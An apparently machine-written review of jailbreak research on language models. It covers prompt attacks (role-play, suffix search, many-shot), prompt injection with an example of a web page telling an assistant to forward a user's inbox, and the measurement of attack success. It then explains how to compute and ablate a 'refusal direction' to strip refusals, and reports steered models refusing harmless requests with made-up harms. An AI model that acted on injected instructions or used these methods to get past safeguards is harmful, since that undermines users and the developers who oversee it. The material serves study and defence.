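# From prompts to internal circuits in jailbreak research on language models

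## Language models, refusals and two ways to attack them

A large language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next, one word or word fragment at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training, part of which teaches them to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is any method that makes such a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024) traces the word to smartphones, where jailbreaking means removing restrictions in the device's software.

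Early jailbreaks were prompts worded so that the model would answer them. These prompt-level attacks left the model itself unchanged. Since 2024, a growing body of research has changed the model instead of the wording. These internal interventions alter either the model's weights (the fixed numbers set by training) or its activations (the numbers it computes from those weights while processing a particular text). Researchers do not yet fully agree on what "jailbreak" means. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the AI company Anthropic's study of its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku, defines jailbreaks as prompting strategies. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for an edit to a model's weights.

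### How a model learns to refuse

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. He, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *JailbreakLens* that it picks up harmful knowledge along with everything else. At this stage, the model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers show the model either examples of good answers, including refusals, or pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. Both methods adjust the weights to make the approved kind of answer more probable.

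The resulting refusals are fairly reliable as long as nobody attacks the model. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models, which refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests when nobody had tampered with them. But this fine-tuning changes what a model tends to answer and leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place, so a jailbreak can still retrieve it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

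Prompt injection is a different attack on the same systems, though people often confuse it with jailbreaking. Many applications build their prompts by joining the developer's instructions to outside text, such as a web page or an email. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in the outside text, and the model follows them. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) traces the problem to the lack of any clear boundary between data and instructions, since the model receives both as one string.

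In a prompt injection attack, a web page that an assistant is summarising might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The user is the victim, and because forwarding email is an ordinary task, refusal training may not be triggered. In a typical jailbreak, the user is the attacker and has to get past refusal training. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) distinguishes the two attacks in much the same way, by their end goal, and classes leaks of personal data and developer instructions as injection.

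The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. However, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely cited list of security risks, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The two can also overlap, since text that an attacker plants on a web page can contain a jailbreak, as Real Python notes. Writers use the phrase "prompt-level injection" for both.

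### One request on its way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of similar layers. Lindsey and colleagues asked one such model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model refused because the two together give off a toxic gas. It will write an advertisement for either one alone, so the refusal depends on combining the two words.

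The software wraps the request in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. It then splits the whole text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, at its own position in the text. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to.

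A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of attention heads, units that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feed-forward part (also "MLP", for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, with $x_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ on entering layer $l$:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

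The plus signs mean that each part adds its output to the stream without replacing what is already there, so later layers can use the outputs of earlier ones. The subscript $1{:}i$ shows that only attention uses information from other positions, so the model can combine "bleach" with "ammonia" only through its attention heads.

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts those scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The model generates refusals in the same way, though companies may also put separate filtering programs around it. Claude usually opens a refusal with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues treat a first token of "I" as a stand-in for the decision to refuse.

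An attacker can interfere with this path by changing the prompts, the activations or the weights. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a way to verify that a server ran a model correctly, assumes an adversary who may tamper with any of the three.

**Text.** This takes only a chat window, or the programming interface that a company sells to developers.

To change a model's activations, an attacker needs control of the model while it runs. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify) on their own hardware has this control, as does someone who has broken into the machines that serve a closed model. The change lasts only as long as the attacker keeps applying it.

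To attack a model through its weights, the attacker needs a copy of them or some way of changing them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists three cases where this is possible: open models, leaked models, and closed models whose owner sells fine-tuning as a service. In the third case, the customer changes the weights without seeing them. The paper cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-3.5. An edit to the weights also persists, and anyone who holds the edited file can copy it.

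Someone who has a model's weights can intervene at all three points, but a chat user can intervene at only one. This is why many experiments on internal interventions use open-weight models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested 21 of them against nine kinds of tampering.

### Features and circuits

A model's activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron typically contributes to many unrelated functions. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units in the activations that represent something recognisable, such as "harmful request". The refusal direction, for example, is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. One way to detect a feature is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations.

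A circuit is a set of connected components that experiments have shown to produce a particular behaviour together. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To find out how, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable substitute for the model out of 30 million features and traced how those features influenced one another. "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

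Lindsey and colleagues applied the same method to refusals. Features for specific dangers feed into more general "harmful request" features, which feed features that promote refusing. Very few of the features they extracted from pretraining text alone had to do with refusal, so they hypothesize that pretraining supplies the separate categories of harm and fine-tuning connects them. The method has serious limitations. It gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why an attention head attended to particular tokens.

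"Circuit-level" strictly refers to a traced and tested set of connections like these. Many papers on jailbreaks use the phrase far more loosely, so its appearance in a title is weak evidence that anyone has found a circuit. For example, He and colleagues apply "circuit" to individual attention heads and feed-forward layers that push a model towards refusing or agreeing. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (Pramanik, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes its attack as a circuit-level intervention. It selects attention heads by ablation, which means removing a component from the computation to see what changes, and scores each head separately. Those heads may well belong to a circuit, but nobody has traced the connections between them.

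### The families of prompt-level attack

The older tradition produced several recurring kinds of attack. In role-play, the user asks the model to answer as a character or inside a story, so that the harmful content becomes part of the fiction. In optimised suffix attacks, which appeared in 2023, a program searches for a string that, when added to a request, makes the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The program guides its search with the model's gradients, which measure how the output changes when the input does. Rewriting attacks rephrase the request or embed it in an innocent-looking task, often using a second language model. Many-shot attacks, from 2024, fill a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying, and the model continues the pattern. Multi-turn attacks, described in the reading list *04 prompt injection*, spread the goal across a conversation so that no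 single message looks bad enough to stop.

### Attack success rate

Researchers compare attacks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases, a small classifier or another language model, and the choice strongly affects the measured rate.

The simplest judge searches the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none, so a useless answer can pass as long as it contains no apology. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, examined a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. The original evidence included a truncated answer that seemed to begin bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, they found that the full answers were mostly vacuous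 or incoherent. They also found that jailbreaks which get past refusal training tend to make the model less capable, so an attacker can get the model to comply and still receive nothing useful.

Their alternative, StrongREJECT, has a language model grade each answer on whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

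"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. A refusal scores zero, as does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. StrongREJECT tested its grader and other automated judges against the median scores of five people who labelled 1,361 answers from four models. Phrase matching overrated answers by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also tended to rank the jailbreak methods in the opposite order from the human scores, with a rank correlation of −0.39, where 1 would be full agreement. StrongREJECT's grader reached a correlation of 0.85. A rival classifier from the HarmBench project reached 0.82, which is some evidence that the test wasn't designed to favour StrongREJECT's own grader.

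Four sets of requests turn up again and again in this research:

| Benchmark | Contents |
|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 requests written by a language model; 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions |
| HarmBench | a test set with 159 "standard behaviors", and its own classifier as judge |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests |
| StrongREJECT | 313 requests in six categories, chosen so that a reader can check the answers |

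The choice of judge can still determine the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 AdvBench requests. Translating the requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to phrase matching, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. Nobody checked that last judge against human labels, so 2.7% can't be taken as the true figure either. The researchers did read the 50 Vicuna answers picked out by their selection procedure, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English. The judges also can't be ranked from lenient to strict, because an attack that nests the request inside a science-fiction story scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the StrongREJECT instructions.

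The number of attempts matters just as much. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, ninety attempts bring that to about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues saw the effect with no jailbreak at all. Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, failed none of the 50 plain requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 100 times at an ordinary level of randomness, the StrongREJECT-style judge found a harmful answer for half of them. (Phrase matching put the figure at 100%, helped along by incoherent and off-topic replies.)

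A gap between two published success rates may reflect the judge or the number of tries more than the attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken careless comparisons to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. They ask that the two rates estimate comparable quantities and that the judge's verdicts reflect the harm people care about. Their analysis covers attacks by prompting, and they note that attacks that need access to the weights call for a different set-up. A 90% success rate also describes a different danger when anyone can type the prompt than when only someone who holds the weights can make the edit.

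## Why researchers turned from prompts to the model's internals

Changing a model's internals requires more access than prompting does, and some idea of what to change. Researchers tried it anyway because they found prompts unsatisfactory as evidence and hard to find. They also had new tools, and a few early results suggested that the effort would be worthwhile.

### A rewritten prompt is a different request

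Suppose a model refuses to explain how to break into a car, then explains it when the question is part of a heist story. The story may have defeated the refusal, or the model may have treated the question as a writing exercise, which it had no reason to refuse. *CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding the features behind refusal, raises this problem with prompt attacks in general, which alter the user's original intent and so can succeed for either reason.

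Researchers can edit a model's internals without changing the prompt. If the model refuses a request before the edit and answers it afterward, the edit caused the change, though it may have affected more than refusal.

An attack success rate doesn't distinguish between jailbreaks that stop a model from refusing a request it represents as harmful and jailbreaks that make the request appear harmless to it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found evidence of both by measuring two internal signals, one for whether the model represents a request as harmful and one for whether it is about to refuse. Some jailbreak prompts suppressed the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Some persuasive prompts changed the harmfulness signal, so that the model represented a harmful request as harmless.

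However, careful design can remove much of the ambiguity while still using prompts. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) places each harmful request and a matched counterpart in the same role-play template, so that the two prompts differ only in the request. Because role-play can only reverse a refusal that exists, the study starts with harmful requests that the model refuses without the role-play. It also counts harmful answers separately from other replies that aren't refusals. After these steps, it intervenes inside the model to find which computations contribute to the change.

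Studying a model's internals doesn't guarantee an explanation either. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) identified, for each of four successful jailbreak prompts, the three features whose activity had risen most compared with the plain request. If those features were responsible for the jailbreak, setting them to zero should have restored the refusal, but it didn't in any of the four cases. The paper attributes this to the effect being spread over many features that compensate for one another. But the experimenters may also have picked the wrong features, since Kim and colleagues argue that a strongly active feature can have little influence on the output. Four cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

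### What prompts cost

Kim and colleagues also object that the automated prompt attacks they discuss take hundreds of search steps for every request, whereas a refusal feature, once found, can be reused on later requests.

They compared the two approaches on a small open-weight model from Google with one billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). With no attack, a safety classifier judged 6.7% of the answers unsafe, averaged over four sets of harmful requests. Three prompt-level attacks produced rates between 3.8% and 13.1%. Removing a refusal direction raised the rate to 33.9%, and their own method raised it to 48.2%.

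Kim and colleagues also had a language model grade the answers from 0 to 5, following a version of StrongREJECT's instructions, and these results were more mixed. Their own method still came first, at 2.50, but removing the refusal direction scored 0.60, barely above the 0.53 for no attack and well below the 1.19 for the best prompt-level attack. So on this model, their internal intervention beat prompts on both measures, while removing the refusal direction produced many answers that a classifier called unsafe but a stricter grader rated nearly worthless.

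Jailbreak prompts can also reduce the model's ability, as Souly and colleagues found. When a separate classifier screens the conversation, attackers disguise the request, the answer or both, and the model has to work with the disguised text. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting loss in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by running two such attacks on questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack left the model with little of its scientific ability. Cunningham and colleagues were still concerned, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage.

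This explanation for the move to internals has an obvious weakness. The people who have to get past such classifiers are outsiders using a closed service, and they can't access the model's activations. People who can edit activations are usually running an open-weight model on their own machines, where nobody forces them to use a classifier. Internal edits can also cause damage. Kim and colleagues warn that removing a whole direction can affect functions unrelated to refusal.

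The GPQA figures matter more to someone trying to measure risk. A jailbreak that severely impairs a model's scientific reasoning is a poor guide to what the model would do if someone removed its refusals without that impairment. An evaluator who wants to know what the unimpaired model would do has a good reason to intervene inside it.

### Open weights, public tools and early results

Studying a model's internals used to require a research group to build its own tools. Lindsey and colleagues, for instance, had to build their 30-million-feature substitute for Claude before they could trace anything through it. In 2024, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope gave outside researchers ready-made tools for examining features in the company's open Gemma models. Kim and colleagues, a university group in South Korea, used components from Gemma Scope's 2025 successor that Google DeepMind had already trained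 for the model they were studying.

Public tools also influence which models people study. A one-billion-parameter model with a full set of tools attracts researchers, but it is far smaller than the models companies sell, and results may not carry over between them.

Developers had a separate incentive to use the model's internals, because a probe can reuse activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues found that this reuse meant a probe needed far less compute than even a small separate classifier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that with GPT-5.6 the company added classifiers that read activations to detect abuse of the model for hacking.

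Early successes also drew researchers to the model's internals. The methods that Kim and colleagues build on include 2023 work on steering by Turner and colleagues and the 2024 refusal-direction result by Arditi and colleagues, who made chat models stop refusing by removing a single direction. After that, newcomers had a simple method to copy and a baseline to beat. These successes explain the field's growth after 2024 better than its beginning, since somebody had to try the idea before it had worked.

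### The argument for testing from within

*Breaking AI on purpose*, published by the University of Florida in February 2026, presents the move as safety engineering. It describes the work of Sumit Kumar Jha, one of the researchers behind *Jailbreaking the Matrix*, whose attack switches off selected attention heads and steers the rest of the computation. Jha argues that hospitals and banks now rely on language models, and that "one cannot just test something like that using prompts from the outside" and call it fine. Developers who find the internal pathway that fails should then know what to strengthen in training and what to monitor. The team also reports that its attack needed less computing power than rival methods.

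The argument is strong for open-weight models, such as the Meta and Microsoft models the team worked on, because testing only with prompts leaves out an attack that anyone who downloads the model can carry out.

The case for internal attacks is weaker for closed services. If an internal attack breaks a model that customers can reach only through a chat window, the developer learns that the model's refusals are fragile under pressure that customers can't apply. That is useful, particularly if the weights might leak, but the developer still doesn't know how long a customer would need to break the service with prompts.

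### How long it takes to break a deployed system with text

Testers of closed services usually look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. The time or money needed to find one is a rough measure of how much protection the safeguards offer.

The best-known figures come from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading models. In December 2025 the UK government announced that the time the institute's testers needed to jailbreak a model had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* limits this difference to certain categories of malicious request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team (its in-house attackers), attributes the improvement to companies' investment in defending against a subset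 of misuse. Jailbreaks for other requests remain much easier. The talk also reports that times vary across companies, from about 30 minutes for some models to about five hours for others.

The 2026 results are similar. In May, The Decoder reported that the institute had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

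The next model, GPT-5.6, followed in July. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's published safety documentation, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning they could see more of the system's workings than a customer can. OpenAI had also spent over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised AI chip) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

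Yet a few weeks later another group, the nonprofit FAR.AI, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, a member of the same family. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the group combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It counted an attack as universal if the attack worked on over three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or hacking. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, which FAR.AI reports as a cost above $14,200.

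The two tests probably gave different results because FAR.AI was recombining known tricks while the institute's experts were inventing new ones, though OpenAI may have fixed some weaknesses between the tests. A model that survives the FAR.AI test is probably safe from an amateur with a list of published jailbreaks, but a skilled team may still break it in an afternoon.

In Anthropic's tests, people working for a bounty tried to make a Claude model guarded by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues report that four attacks got past an earlier set of classifiers on all eight questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The testers estimated that these attacks took 27 hours each on average. Testers spent about 1,736 hours in total on the newest version and found one serious attack,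 after 30 hours, but it did not get answers to all eight questions at that level of detail. Bounty hunters also failed to find a complete universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme later found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

Automation has made attacks more likely to succeed elsewhere too. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack had succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers, which human testers had fully defeated only once in over 3,700 hours.

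In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that four private testing firms had found no jailbreak of the company's newest flagship model that met its criteria. The criteria take into account both how much forbidden behaviour an attack unlocks and how much ability the model loses. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with hacking, and the company says it put mitigations in place for them. One part of those searches used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours.

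Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, since OpenAI's attack programs wrote those prompts to defeat earlier models. New releases also don't always resist jailbreaks better than the ones before them. In November, thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's statement that it had adjusted when the two new models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

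These numbers are not comparable enough to join into a single curve, because the testers differ in skill and access and disagree on what makes a jailbreak universal. Still, breaking the best-defended systems now takes hours of expert work or a lot of computing. That may have encouraged academic groups to work on open-weight models, where they can run useful experiments on a small budget.

### A shift or an addition

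Pramanik and colleagues describe their attack as "a new paradigm", and it is tempting to picture a field that used to write prompts and now edits activations. The dates don't support that picture:

| Date | Attacks through text | Work inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Optimised suffix attacks appear | Turner and colleagues publish work on steering |
| 2024 | Many-shot attacks appear | Arditi and colleagues remove refusal with one direction; Gemma Scope appears |
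| 2025 | The UK government reports a roughly 40-fold rise in the time needed for a universal jailbreak | Lindsey and colleagues trace refusal features in Claude; *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes two signals |
| January to April 2026 | Cunningham and colleagues measure the ability lost to disguised prompts | The University of Florida argues for testing from within; Kim and colleagues select refusal features by their influence |
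| May to July 2026 | Testers break GPT-5.5 in six hours; FAR.AI publishes its price comparison | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 with classifiers that read activations |
| August to November 2026 | OpenAI reports stronger resistance in Astra, then regressions in GPT-6.2 | *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* combines matched prompts with internal interventions |

Researchers were already intervening on models' internals in 2023, and work on prompts never stopped. Kim and colleagues, who have good reason to promote internal work, wrote in April 2026 that researchers still study jailbreaks primarily through prompts. A list of notable results can't show whether internal work is catching up, which would take a yearly count of papers of each kind.

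Prompts also still matter because they are the usual way for outsiders to attack a closed system. Although OpenAI holds Astra's weights and could alter them, it put its automated effort into finding adversarial prompts because those are what its customers could send.

Researchers have added internal methods to the study of prompts, and many now use both together. *SpecCloak* (October 2026) studies a prompt-level attack that presents harmful programming requests as engineering specifications, and uses internal interventions to investigate why this framing weakens refusal. Attackers can also use the combination. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) uses refusal signals inside a model to guide an automated search for jailbreak prompts, which an attacker could then try on closed models.

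## The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found that they could turn refusal off or on in each one by changing its activations along a single direction. Refusal could easily have depended on a much more complicated pattern, because a model's activations at each token position consist of thousands of numbers. Chat models also refuse requests on varied topics, including weapons, fraud, stalking and defamation, and word those refusals differently.

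### Computing the direction

The method compares harmful requests with harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues took the harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and two similar collections. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, such as describing two benefits of going to college. They used 128 requests of each kind to compute candidate directions and 32 more of each kind to choose among them. They kept all of these requests out of the final tests.

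They ran every request through the model and recorded the residual stream at the markers that follow the user's text. These markers are the same for every request, and by then the model has read the whole request but hasn't started its answer. In symbols, the refusal direction is:

$$r = \text{mean}(\text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(\text{harmless})$$

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to any one request. Requests about bomb-making and blackmail have little in common except that the model refuses both, so what remains should mostly reflect the difference between harmful and harmless requests. But if the harmful requests also tend to be longer or blunter, $r$ will include that difference too.

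Each combination of layer and marker gives its own $r$, so a model can have hundreds of candidates. To compare them quickly, Arditi and colleagues measured the probability that the model would begin its answer with a word that usually opens a refusal, such as "I". They chose the candidate whose removal reduced this probability most on harmful requests, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to make the model likely to refuse harmless requests. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged. The candidate also could not come from the last layers, because removing one of those might only stop the model from producing the word "I".

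The procedure selects a direction for its effect on 64 requests, so success on those requests proves little. Stronger evidence is that the chosen direction also worked on new requests, and that all 13 models had a candidate that met the conditions. Llama 3 70B barely met them, since adding its chosen direction gave only about a 53% chance that the model would begin its response to a harmless request with a refusal (converted from the paper's average log-odds), compared with over 99.9% for the smaller Llama 3 8B.

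### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. If they average (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones, the difference is $r$ = (2, 0). Dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat r$ = (1, 0), which has the same direction but a length of 1.

For any activation $v$, the product $v\cdot\hat r$ measures how far $v$ lies along the direction. Removal subtracts exactly that much:

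$$v' = v - (v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

For example, a harmful request at (2.5, 0.8) lies 2.5 along the refusal direction, so removing that direction moves it to (0, 0.8). The second number doesn't change, which is why the edit can leave most of the model's other information alone. In a real model, the edit changes one direction out of thousands.

Addition simply adds $r$. A harmless request at (1.2, 0.9) moves to (3.2, 0.9), close to the harmful average.

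### The two causal tests

In the first test, Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token position, so that no part of the model could use it. They gave each model the 100 JailbreakBench requests and scored the answers in two ways. The refusal score is the share of answers that phrase matching counts as refusals. The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labeled safe.

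Removing the refusal direction lowered refusal rates and produced unsafe answers across the models. For Llama 3 8B, the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15.

The gap between 0.01 and 0.15 means at least 14% of the edited model's answers contained no refusal phrase but still weren't harmful. Arditi and colleagues give examples from other models. An edited Llama 3 70B responded to a request for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat by offering to help and then explaining that the Earth is round. An edited Gemma 7B answered a request for a bomb tutorial with essentially a recipe for a bath bomb.

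In the second test, Arditi and colleagues did the opposite, adding $r$ at a single layer while the models responded to 100 harmless Alpaca requests. The models began refusing those too. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses "can put strain on the body". It also refused to list some verbs in the present continuous, saying this would be illegal and unethical. These responses were clearly refusals, since the model made up harms to justify them.

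Removing the refusal direction did not simply stop the model from writing its usual refusal phrases. When Arditi and colleagues asked the edited Llama 3 8B to repeat the sentence it normally used to refuse a bomb request, it did so.

### The effect on other abilities

A model might stop refusing only because the edit has damaged it, which would be a much less interesting result. To check for this, Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests on copies of the models with the removal written into the weights, which is mathematically equivalent to removing the direction as the model runs. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions. The table gives scores before and after the edit for the largest model in each family, and for Qwen 7B, whose GSM8K score fell the most.

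| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

Most of the changes on MMLU and GSM8K are too small to distinguish from noise, but all 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited one suggested motives for the cover-up. Arditi and colleagues point out that questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the things models refuse. But correcting a false premise isn't the same as refusing a harmful request, so the direction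 seems to affect more than refusal.

### Why zero may be the wrong target

In the worked example, removing the refusal direction moved the harmful request to 0 on the first axis, but harmless requests sit at 1. The edit overshot them and may have produced an activation that rarely or never occurs in normal use.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, make this objection. Plain removal assumes that zero means "no refusal", and they argue that nothing justifies the assumption, since typical activations often lie far from zero. An affine function is one that allows a constant offset, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Their correction removes the component along the direction, then puts back the amount that an average harmless request has:

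$$v' = v - (v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r + (m\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

Here $m$ is the harmless average, (1, 1), so $m\cdot\hat r$ is 1 and the harmful request ends up at (1, 0.8) instead of (0, 0.8). Adding $r$ after the correction would move it to (3, 0.8), which has the same first coordinate as the harmful average.

The other obvious way to suppress refusal is to subtract $r$ from everything. The example shows how the three edits differ:

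| Edit | Harmful request | Average harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2.5, 0.8) | (1, 1) |
| Subtract $r$ | (0.5, 0.8) | (−1, 1) |
| Plain removal | (0, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Corrected removal | (1, 0.8) | (1, 1) |

Subtraction works reasonably well on the harmful request but moves the harmless one far from its normal position. *Representation Surgery* (2024), a theoretical paper on affine edits, proves that shifting by the difference between two averages is optimal in the least-squares sense. But the proof covers only edits applied to examples of one kind, so it doesn't justify shifting the harmless requests as well.

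Arditi and colleagues had already compared subtraction with plain removal. Both suppressed refusal in Llama 3 8B about equally well. They also measured how badly each model predicted the original model's answers to harmless requests. The loss was 0.195 for the original model, 0.213 after removal and 0.441 after subtraction. A plot of Gemma 7B's activations suggested that removal did less harm because it left harmless requests fairly close to their usual range. So the overshoot that Marshall and colleagues describe is possible in principle, but it seems to have done little damage in the models that Arditi and colleagues tested.

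Marshall and colleagues also applied plain removal to a chat model from the RWKV v5 family, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, and the model produced strings of digits and word fragments. With the correction, it wrote coherent text. They inspected its activations and concluded that plain removal was far too strong an intervention in this model, unlike in Llama 2.

Marshall and colleagues tested the correction on ten open-weight models, using Llama 3 70B to judge whether each answer was a refusal. The correction also made steering more predictable. When they only added a multiple of $r$ to Llama 3 8B's activations, the model still refused harmful requests at a setting where it answered harmless ones. With the correction, the model either answered both kinds of request or refused both at a given setting. Control was still imperfect, and none of the methods they tried worked on some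 models. They also chose where to edit each model by looking at the results, which makes their method harder to reproduce and may make it look better than it is.

Later comparisons don't consistently favor either version. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested both on newer transformers. On Qwen2.5 72B, plain removal produced unsafe answers to just under 90% of harmful requests, compared with 57% for the affine version. On Gemma 2 9B the order reversed, with just under half for plain removal and 78% for the affine version. Plain removal edited every layer and the affine method edited only one, so some of the difference may come from the choice of layers. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) edited only the last layer of eight models and found that plain removal could disturb harmless answers because activations lie far from zero. In some models, the affine correction disturbed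 even more of these answers.

Siu and colleagues also found a problem that neither version explains. They took five models whose refusals had been weakened and tried to restore them by adding the direction at increasing strengths. In all five models the response rose and fell, whereas it should have kept rising if refusal increased along a line. At higher strengths, Gemma 2 9B gave more unsafe answers than it had without any steering. Either refusal doesn't follow a straight line in these models or the difference of averages is a poor estimate of the right direction.

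### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. They mean that removing it largely stops models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. Experiments support both claims, but readers can easily take "necessary" and "sufficient" to mean more than the experiments show.

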